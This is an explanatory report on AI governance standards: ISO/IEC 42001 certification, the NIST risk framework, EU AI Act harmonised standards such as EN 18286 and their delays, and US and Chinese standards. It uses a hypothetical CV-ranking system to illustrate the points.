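### Certificates and who holds them

Private certification bodies, not ISO, award certificates, and they work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditors. The certifier first reviews the company's documents and its readiness for a full audit. It then visits, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. The company has to deal with any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, which is valid for three years. During that time, the certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, a shorter check of selected parts of the system, and it repeats the full audit before the certificate expires.

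Certifiers are also checked. DQS, a German certifier, says its accreditation by the US body ANAB covers competence, impartiality and consistent auditing. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) says the standard is meant to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. Without such requirements, an auditor who knows how to check a factory's purchasing records might accept a bias test that used the wrong data.

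Some of the best-known certificates are older than that standard. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe in November 2024. A year later AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, meaning that the auditors found nothing wrong with how it managed those services in the parts they examined. That result does not imply that they checked how often Transcribe gets a word wrong, and the certificate gave no assurance about Amazon's other AI products.

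Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified its AI management system. OpenAI reports that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models. OpenAI uses the word "certifications" for its standards on information security and privacy, but not in the sentence about ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, lists OpenAI as a certificate holder, along with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and IBM.

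These names show that leading companies in the industry have been certified, but they are little evidence of how widespread certification is. The worldwide survey for 2024 covers 16 management system standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. For comparison, Global STD lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on information security.

CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", but notes that a certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent the misuse of Claude. If buyers treated the mark as an assessment of the product, the result would be the unwarranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe, even if every audit was excellent.

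### NIST's four functions

The US framework from NIST that lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI also describes how an organisation should manage its risks. It groups this work under four functions.

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities, training and a culture in which staff can raise concerns. It supports the other three functions throughout.
- **Map** establishes the context. The ranker's provider would write down which jobs the software is for, who is affected and what could go wrong, and might conclude that it should not build the product.
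- **Measure** covers the choice of metrics, the tests and the tracking of known risks over time. Where the provider cannot measure a risk, it should document that too.
- **Manage** covers the response. The provider ranks the risks, decides whether to go ahead, assigns people and money to the most serious ones, and makes sure that somebody can switch the system off.

These functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, which describe outcomes, such as an organisation understanding and documenting the legal requirements that apply to it. Organisations choose the outcomes that suit them, and NIST does not intend the list as a checklist or a fixed sequence of steps.

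Each requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 contains the word "shall", so an auditor can find that a company has failed to meet it. A company cannot fail the NIST framework in this way, and the framework has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. A provider that tells an employer it "uses the NIST framework" may have worked through all 72 subcategories or only six, so the employer would need to ask which ones and see the results.

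NIST's looser framework is free, and a start-up with five employees can begin by mapping its risks without paying a consultant or an auditor. The framework also gives more help with measurement than ISO/IEC 42001. A company could use NIST's material to decide which tests the ranker needs, and use a management system to make sure somebody runs them before each release.

### A risk to the company and a risk to the applicant

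Suppose the ranker gives low scores to people with employment gaps and so passes over 200 qualified applicants a year, most of them women, who had been caring for children or relatives.

The company might assess this hazard against its own objectives. Hardly any of the 200 will find out why they were rejected, so the company expects one successful claim in five years, costing €100,000. Collecting better data and retraining the model would cost €150,000. If the company counts nothing else, it will accept the risk and leave the ranker as it is.

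The applicants lose a chance of a job and probably suffer unlawful discrimination, and this harm is the same whether or not anyone sues. If the employer stops telling applicants that software ranks them, its legal risk falls because fewer people complain, but the risk to applicants stays the same or grows.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting this requirement because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective. The Commission reported this in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025.

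The definitions of risk support this. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. *Artificial intelligence* (iTeh Standards, 2026) includes part of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard written for Article 17. The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights. The severity of that interference depends on how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, and whether they are under 18 or especially exposed. By this definition, the harm to all 200 applicants counts even if none of them goes to court.

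The objectives differ as well. A company adopts ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue its own aims for AI responsibly and to improve over time, whereas an Article 17 system is meant to ensure that each high-risk product complies with the law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, drew the same distinction between standards centred on organisations and standards centred on products. The researchers still thought that new European standards could reuse some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

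The Commission's objection is sound, but the international standard is better than the €100,000 calculation might suggest. It requires a company to consider the consequences for individuals and societies, so an impact assessment that ignored the 200 applicants would be a poor one. The weakness is that the company sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, so it can describe the harm to applicants accurately, decide that it is acceptable, and still conform.

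EVS, the Estonian standards body, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard, under the name EN ISO/IEC 42001. Its adoption as a European standard does not change the Commission's assessment.

### What EN 18286 demands of a provider

EN 18286:2026 appeared in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation in the EU's Official Journal to 14 October. EN 18286 is the only document discussed here that was written for the AI Act.

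In ISO 9001, quality includes what customers expect. The customer for software that ranks job applications is the employer, who may be happy if it cuts 400 applications to 20 in a minute. The draft of EN 18286 redefines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant's right not to suffer discrimination therefore becomes part of the product's quality, even though the applicant is not the customer and the employer may never ask about it.

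*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, matches the clauses of the October 2025 draft to the thirteen elements of Article 17. The committee later changed some clause numbers and titles, but the draft gives a good idea of the work involved.

The provider begins by identifying the laws that apply to its system and writing a strategy for complying with them. For each essential requirement of the Act, such as human oversight or accuracy, it chooses a method of compliance. This can be a harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard or its own solution. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it records why and which parts of the requirement remain uncovered.

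Engineers then turn the legal requirements into testable design requirements. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is too vague to test directly. The ranker's provider might translate it into "sensitivity of at least 75% in every age group". The provider has to write test plans with acceptance criteria, run the tests under reproducible conditions and complete them before selling the ranker. The draft also covers how data is handled, from collection to deletion.

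The system also covers suppliers. If the ranker is built on another company's language model, the provider must evaluate that company, tell it the provider's requirements, check what it delivers and re-evaluate it later. According to CMS, organisations often overlook externally supplied models and datasets.

Many of the requirements apply after the sale. The provider must actively monitor the ranker, using logs, complaints and feedback from employers, and define in advance which results will trigger corrective action. It must also control every change and judge whether it amounts to a substantial modification. If the ranker keeps learning in use, the provider can plan and test certain changes beforehand, and it must tell employers about the changes it has made. The provider usually has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure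 is disrupted. It may send a provisional report first and complete it later.

The draft also makes top management answerable for the system and requires documents that an authority can understand, written in an official EU language. An annex describes how to consult affected people, such as jobseekers with disabilities, from the first design stage onwards. But the annex is "informative", meaning a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

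A company with an ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 system does not have to start again, because two annexes in the draft show which clauses correspond. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both the international standard, as a credential for customers around the world, and the European one, for its legal benefit. It warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. The draft lets providers adapt how they implement the system to their size, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

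The ranker's provider must pass an outside audit to get the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the AI Act lets providers of recruitment software verify for themselves that their quality management systems meet Article 17. An employer that wants an independent opinion might therefore get one only on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that the Commission found unsuitable.

### Good records of a harmful product

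A company can meet every requirement of a management system standard and still sell a product that harms people. Suppose the ranker's provider decides that sensitivity for qualified applicants with career breaks may be up to 25 percentage points lower than for others. It measures a gap of 22 points, files the report, obtains the required signatures and releases the version. The auditor finds the records in order, but the ranker still rejects carers. She could ask how the company chose 25 points and whether anyone had read the impact assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap that would let her judge the company's limit too high.

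EN 18286 narrows this gap, because the threshold has to satisfy the law as well as the company, but does not close it. Like Bisconti and Galisai, the Joint Research Centre researchers doubt that general standards can set error thresholds for every system. They expect standards to define how a provider must choose and justify its own thresholds, but a provider can document a careless or self-interested justification as thoroughly as a good one.

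A certified company's records also cover only what its staff thought to examine. Anthropic described rigorous testing and monitoring as a key element of its certified management system. About a year later, the first of its four cybersecurity incidents occurred in a test environment that nobody had properly checked. One case cannot show whether certification reduces accidents, but this one does show that a certificate should not reassure anyone about a particular test, especially one the auditors did not examine.

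Defenders of management systems reply that the alternative is worse, because no test before release can keep an AI product safe afterwards. Oracle, a cloud provider with an interest in the matter because it is seeking certification, argues that the outputs of AI systems cannot always be guaranteed in advance, so a management system is essential. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has less commercial interest and takes a similar view of EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says consumers benefit because legal requirements become practical processes that others can verify.

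The reply is right about what happens after a release. The careful provider whose ranker undervalued foreign degrees could withdraw it after three weeks only if someone collected the complaints, knew which customers had that version, and had the authority to act even if sales suffered, and good test results from before the sale don't help with any of this.

But a quick withdrawal does not help the applicants whom the ranker has already rejected. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence of how the provider runs its business, including the scope of any certificate, and for test results for the version the buyer is about to use, on applicants like the buyer's own.

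## European standards that carry legal force

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figure or test method. A company that sells applicant-ranking software cannot tell from the Act whether a sensitivity of 75% is enough. EU lawmakers leave such details to technical standards, as they have long done for toys and lifts. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard can gain a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

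### From a legal duty to a cited standard

A harmonised standard for the AI Act comes about in seven steps.

1. Lawmakers set essential requirements. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They mostly describe what a provider must achieve and leave the method open.
2. The Commission requests standards. The European Commission has asked for them in ten areas, which include most of these subjects, quality management and conformity assessment.
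3. A committee writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for this work in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. Commission officials attend meetings as observers and can point out problems early, but they do not write the text.
4. National standards bodies comment and vote. During a public consultation called the enquiry, each body collects comments in its own country and takes a position on the draft. A formal vote on the final text normally follows.
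5. The drafters include an annex that matches the clauses of the standard to articles of the Act.
6. The Commission reviews the published standard to see whether it accurately reflects the law.
7. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

A private committee cannot make EU law, so a standard's legal effect depends on the last step. Between July and October 2026, for example, a provider could buy and follow EN 18286, the new standard on quality management, but this gave it no presumption of conformity. The annex then limits which of the Act's requirements the presumption covers. If no clause of a standard corresponds to the Act's rules on human oversight, a provider that follows the whole standard still has to show by other means that its oversight meets those rules.

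### What the presumption does and its limits

Suppose an authority suspects that the ranker's provider releases new versions without proper checks. If the provider has used its own method of quality management, it has to explain why that method satisfies the law. If it has followed a cited standard, the authority has to show that the provider's quality management still doesn't satisfy the law. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

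An authority can still successfully challenge a provider that relies on a standard. It might find that the provider skipped a step, so the presumption of conformity does not apply to that part. It might also show that the system breaks the law even though the provider followed every clause.

The presumption also applies only to the requirements of the AI Act. A rejected applicant who sues under equality law must prove discrimination under that law's rules, and the provider cannot defeat her claim by showing that it followed a standard. The conformity assessment is still required, although the presumption makes part of it easier.

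### Other ways to comply, and who checks

A provider can ignore the harmonised standards and prove compliance in its own way. The ranker's provider might write its own bias test, explain why it chose the test cases and limits, and keep the results. The legal requirements are the same, but the provider has to do more of the technical and legal work and cannot be sure that an authority will accept the outcome. A large company with its own lawyers can bear that uncertainty more easily than a five-person start-up.

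Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least as good. The European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would use common specifications to replace deficient standards, in an inquiry that also covered the secrecy of JTC 21's minutes. This power gives the Commission some leverage over a slow committee, but the Commission would have to find the technical expertise itself.

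The procedure for checking a system depends on its use:

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exam scoring and most other uses listed in Annex III of the Act | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied cited harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise an outside assessor, called a notified body |
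| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever the law on that product prescribes, which is often a notified body |

Without a standard, providers of biometric systems therefore cannot choose self-assessment. Once JTC 21 has finished its work, providers of some of the most intrusive systems will be able to avoid an outside check by following the standards. Whether that is acceptable depends on how demanding the standards are.

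Some product laws similarly let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body. According to recital 20 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, manufacturers who have this choice keep it when they add high-risk AI to a product.

### The applicant-ranking system's route to market

Assume that the software company wants to launch its ranker in January 2028, when the high-risk rules will apply to recruitment software.

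It first checks whether it can avoid those rules. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling.

The company then chooses a method for meeting each requirement. If it chose in December 2026, it could use EN 18286 for its quality management system, but for most other requirements it would have to devise its own approach or work from drafts that may change. For human oversight, it might decide that recruiters must see the reasons for a low score and be able to override it. It also has to choose the measures and limits for accuracy, and what the software logs and for how long.

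The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its engineers built and tested the ranker as documented. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the ranker in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the software before the first employer uses it. An authority can later ask for the documents and act on complaints.

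The outcome would be different if the company launched in October 2027. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the high-risk rules do not apply to a type and model of system that a provider lawfully put on the market before the start date of 2 December 2027. If the company sells a single copy before then, it can keep selling the system without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same, so an employer could buy an unassessed ranker in 2029.

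A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Replacing the ranker's model with a large language model would presumably count, but it is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer applications would. Providers can therefore keep the exemption by leaving an old system alone, even when an update would make it fairer. This is a poor incentive for software that becomes less accurate as jobs and applicants change.

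### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed that too, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline of the Act.

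Progress has been slow partly because the committee could not simply adopt existing international standards. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to publish, reports that in 2024 the committee declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context. The Commission's later objection to ISO/IEC 42001, whose concept of risk does not fit the Act, makes the decision easier to understand. But it meant that experts who mostly have other jobs had to write new documents on subjects where test methods are immature. By March 2025 the committee had published a health and safety paper with tips for managing stress from heavy workloads. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) mentioned the paper in April and projected that the drafts would enter public consultation one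 after another over the summer, but the first, on quality management, did not come out until 30 October.

Two weeks earlier, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. If the enquiry had a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC would publish without a formal vote.

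One objection to the small group is that it concentrates influence. Experts who can join at short notice are likely to work for organisations that pay for their time. A working group that receives a nearly finished text also has less chance to change the text's structure than one that wrote it.

A more practical problem with skipping the formal vote is that a standard can be published with defects its drafters already know about. Under the measures, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts to prepare after publishing the first. Suppose a disability organisation points out that the draft on bias contains no test for applicants with long gaps in their employment. Enough national bodies support the draft anyway, so CEN and CENELEC publish it without the test. If the Commission cites that version, a provider can rely on it until a better one replaces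 it.

CEN and CENELEC answer that the measures are temporary, that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that they consulted the organisations representing groups such as consumers and small companies. Their point about urgency is also fair, because a provider with no standard may test less well than one with an imperfect standard. The Commission's review is a further safeguard, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not reflect the law. But the shortcut makes that review more important, and the public can see little of it. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

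In October 2026, the Commission also proposed reforms that would speed up European standardisation in general and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### One standard cited, the others in draft

EN 18286 was the first to complete the process. Voting closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards, and Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

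EN 18286 was written for Article 17, on quality management. Its citation does not give providers any presumption that their data are good enough under Article 10 or that their systems are accurate enough under Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a larger set of standards for high-risk AI, and providers need the rest of the set for those two articles.

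There is some legal doubt about whether the presumption covers even Article 17. In its revised request for standards, the European Commission describes Article 40 of the Act as giving the presumption for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. In recital 21 of the 2026 regulation, lawmakers refer more broadly to a presumption for "requirements or obligations", which would include Article 17. The Commission would have had little reason to cite the standard if it thought the citation had no effect. A cautious provider will still keep evidence that its system satisfies Article 17 itself.

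The other drafts are at different stages. The table draws on a July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's portal on quality and standards. It also includes later information about individual drafts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Document | Last recorded stage before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
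| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In enquiry from May; German consultation closed on 11 November |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Slovenian edition of the draft dated July, so probably in enquiry by then |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Number uncertain | No general draft among the main ones listed in July |
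| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development in July |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development in July |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Slovenian edition of the draft dated July, so probably in enquiry by then |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

The dates for the risk management standard come from the draft's cover (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and the German standards body's page for it (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards sells the Slovenian editions of the drafts on logging and cybersecurity. On 21 October, the European Parliament's research service still described everything except EN 18286 as in development.

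Standards for accuracy and robustness are the hardest to trace. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 uses the number 18229-2 for a standard on these subjects, but the Luxembourg list uses that number for transparency. The committee seems to have divided the material differently since. The list includes a narrower draft on the accuracy of computer vision, which would not help a provider whose system ranks job applicants' CVs.

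EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public consultation to its citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in spring 2027, counting from May 2026, or at the end of August 2027, counting from the start of the German consultation in September 2026. At the same pace, a draft whose consultation starts after 18 December 2026 will not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the duties for recruitment software begin. Skipping the formal vote could save time, but several standards may still arrive too late for a provider to build its product around them.

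### The law waits for the standards

The duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. By the end of 2025 it was clear that hardly any standards would be ready in time. The European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the start of the duties would be tied to the availability of standards, but would be no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the link to standards. Under the final Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties start on those two dates whether or not the standards are ready.

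In recitals 2 and 40, lawmakers give two main reasons for the postponement: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment.

Sources disagree on when the regulation was adopted. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but a footnote in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The May date is probably a slip for 29 June. The official text is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, six days before the original duties would have begun.

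The best argument for the delay is that some providers could not have complied on time. Without harmonised standards, a provider of facial recognition software needs a notified body, and the system for designating those bodies was also behind schedule. Other providers could have complied, but at a higher cost. They would have had to invent a method of complying with each article, and might have had to replace it a year later when the standards came out. Authorities in different countries might also have reached different conclusions about the same product. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports relief among banks, whose credit-scoring systems are high-risk.

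The delay also disadvantages people who had no part in causing it. A large employer that receives 40,000 applications a year will rank about 53,000 more applicants during the 16 months before the postponed duties begin. Equality and data protection law still apply, but applicants who suspect bias will not have the records and explanations that the AI Act was supposed to secure. In recital 2, lawmakers promise simpler compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That may be true once the rules apply, but until then applicants will have less protection than originally planned. For some, the loss will last longer, because systems already on the market are exempt and the later start date allows more systems to qualify.

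Critics can also reply that the standards were always voluntary. The requirements have been public since 2024, and providers were free to work out their own ways of meeting them. Some of the postponed duties hardly need a technical standard. For example, an employer could, without waiting for JTC 21, tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to assess them, but that duty was also postponed to December 2027.

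The case for delay is strong for facial recognition, because the law required an outside check that few bodies were authorised to provide. It is much weaker for the ranker, whose provider does its own assessment. Lawmakers could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the original date for the simpler duties to inform people. The timetable would have been more complicated, but applicants would have been informed in the meantime.

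Fixed dates improve on the Commission's first proposal in one respect. Under that proposal, finishing the standards early would have made the duties apply before the latest dates, so companies with experts on the committee would have had a reason not to hurry. Some of that incentive remains, because lawmakers have now shown that they will move a deadline when the standards are late. In recital 40, they ask the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays.

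### Why one standard cannot set every threshold

Even a complete set of standards would not show the ranker's provider whether a sensitivity of 75% is enough. The planned standards are mostly horizontal, meaning they apply to all sectors, and no single number would make sense for every sector.

If a general standard required every high-risk system to find at least 95% of the cases it is looking for, hospital software that sorts emergency patients would pass even if it sent 50 out of 1,000 urgent patients to the slow queue. Doctors might well consider that too many. The same standard would fail a perfect system for ranking job applicants if an employer had 20 interview places and 400 applicants, of whom 100 were qualified. The system would fill all 20 places with qualified people but find only 20% of them, because the number of interviews limits how many it can select.

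According to the scope published in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope also excludes risks to the organisation itself, so a provider could not accept a harm to applicants merely because lawsuits would cost less than retraining the model.

But the provider still chooses the limit. If it tolerates a gap of 25 percentage points in sensitivity for applicants with career breaks, it can claim to have followed the standard. Once the Commission has cited the standard, an authority that considers the gap too large has to show that the gap breaches the law, and the standard contains no number to support its case.

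There are reasons for a standard not to set numerical limits. A number that a committee fixed in 2027 might be outdated two years later, and providers that could do better might stop at the minimum. Any limit on differences between groups would also require choosing between measures of fairness that cannot all be satisfied at once. But if nobody else makes these choices, the company that profits from the product will.

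As a remedy, Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods, with sector profiles for thresholds. People who know each sector would then choose its thresholds, and authorities would have a common measure for comparing products. However, the standardisation system would have to produce more documents when it has not yet delivered the general standards.

EU lawmakers adopted part of this idea in recital 21 of the 2026 regulation, where they call on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, so that a maker of medical devices, for example, does not have to test and document the same thing twice. The regulation goes further for machinery, which now comes mainly under its own law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law by August 2028, and manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until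 suitable machinery standards exist.

The combined standards are meant to build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, and so far it has cited only one. They are also meant for products that have their own sector law, and recruitment software has none. The recital doesn't include a request for a hiring profile, so the ranker's provider would still set its own limits even if all the planned standards were ready on time.

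## International, American and Chinese standards, and the gap for general-purpose AI

The company that makes the applicant-ranking system may also want customers in Chicago and Shanghai, where the EU's harmonised standards have no legal force. It could follow international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. American AI standards are voluntary too, but China makes some of its national standards compulsory. All these standards are more useful to a company with a single-purpose product than to the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model that people use for thousands of tasks.

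### SC 42's programme

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, is responsible for international AI standards. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating national bodies, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed 43 published documents from the committee and 49 in development. The table sorts them by kind, though some would fit in two rows.

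| Kind | Published | In development | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, concepts and overviews | 10 | 12 | Published: the basic AI vocabulary. Pending: an amendment that adds generative AI to it |
| Organisation and oversight | 7 | 10 | Published: ISO/IEC 42001, and the 2025 documents on impact assessment and on certifiers. Pending: guidance on human oversight |
| Testing and system properties | 13 | 23 | Published: treatment of bias, explainability, an overview of AI testing. Pending: logging, red teaming |
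| Data | 13 | 4 | Published: a six-part series on data quality. Pending: an overview of synthetic data |

The published documents are quite useful to the CV ranker's provider. The one on bias, for example, covers models that classify cases or predict a number, and a model that scores CVs does one or the other.

Developers of language models will find less that applies to them. None of the published documents has generative AI in its title, though five of the pending ones do. Most of the work on testing is also still to come. In June, 23 of the 49 pending documents had not reached a first committee draft, including the one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

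The working groups' roadmaps in the business plan suggest that the committee will take years to catch up. One group planned work on data management for AI agents within a year. Another expected to identify possible projects on agents within three years, and a third listed a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years ahead. Nine months after the committee circulated this plan, OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal.

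### The United States: agents and adoption

The US government leaves most technical standards to private bodies and supports them with research and guidance from NIST. In 2025 NIST began a pilot to speed up standards development with "zero drafts". It collects comments, writes a first text and hands it to a private standards body, which develops it under its own rules. The first subjects were testing and the documentation of models and datasets. Starting from a complete text can save a committee months, but it also gives the drafter a lot of influence over the final standard.

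NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its aims have changed along with its name. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, presents standards mainly as a way to get companies and the public to adopt agents, and also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". CAISI wants industry to lead the drafting and the United States to lead in international standards bodies. It also supports research on agent security and identity, and open-source protocols that let agents work with other software.

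The security work is still substantial. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. If a website's operator can identify which company runs an agent and what the user has authorised the agent to do, the operator can refuse an action or complain to the right company. But an agent that invites applicants to interviews could be secure, identifiable and compatible with every calendar program, and still favour men. References to diversity, equity and inclusion are also due to be removed from NIST's risk management framework, so an employer can expect the new American work to help more with protecting its systems than with treating applicants fairly.

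Voluntary documents can gain force later. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

### China: recommended and mandatory standards

China Daily's headline *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) indicates the scale of Chinese standardisation. Chinese national standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, while those with "GB/T" are recommended.

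China has a mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* confirms that the standard is in force and that it supplies the technical detail for a government regulation. A broader standard on the safety of generative AI services, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is only recommended.

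SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from the European standards bodies' office in China, describes drafts of two more mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The other covers agents that can operate a user's device or call other software.

| Subject | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025) | Mandatory | In force since 1 September 2025 |
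| Basic safety of generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) | Recommended | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
| Security of human-like AI services | Mandatory | Approval for publication expected in April 2027 |
| Security of agent applications | Mandatory | Approved as an 18-month project in June 2026 |

China also has trouble getting its standards ready in time. The regulation on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026, about nine months before the committee expects to finish the matching standard.

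The Standardization Administration of China (2026) notice approving the agent project names the telecoms company China Mobile as one of three lead drafters. The draft that SESEC describes sets requirements for an agent's identity, permissions, tool use and data collection. It also requires that a person be able to intervene in high-risk operations and that the agent have logs, monitoring and an emergency shutdown. Yi Xin (2026), in a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua, writes that the standard will turn broad safety rules into requirements that laboratories can test, and will give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. A company would then be unable to ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, as it can in the EU.

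Other Chinese documents cover how agents work together. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares the identity scheme to an identity card. China and the United States are thus working separately on the same problem. If they choose incompatible solutions, a website that serves both markets may have to support two ways of recognising an agent.

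Other documents are less settled or less specific. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a July draft standard for grading AI applications by security risk. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September.

### Talks in Shanghai

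Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee JTC 21, spoke at a standards forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the committee used the visit to talk to the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and the Chinese national committee on AI standards. They compared their regulatory frameworks and looked for ways to cooperate on governance, testing and methods, but CEN-CENELEC reports no joint project.

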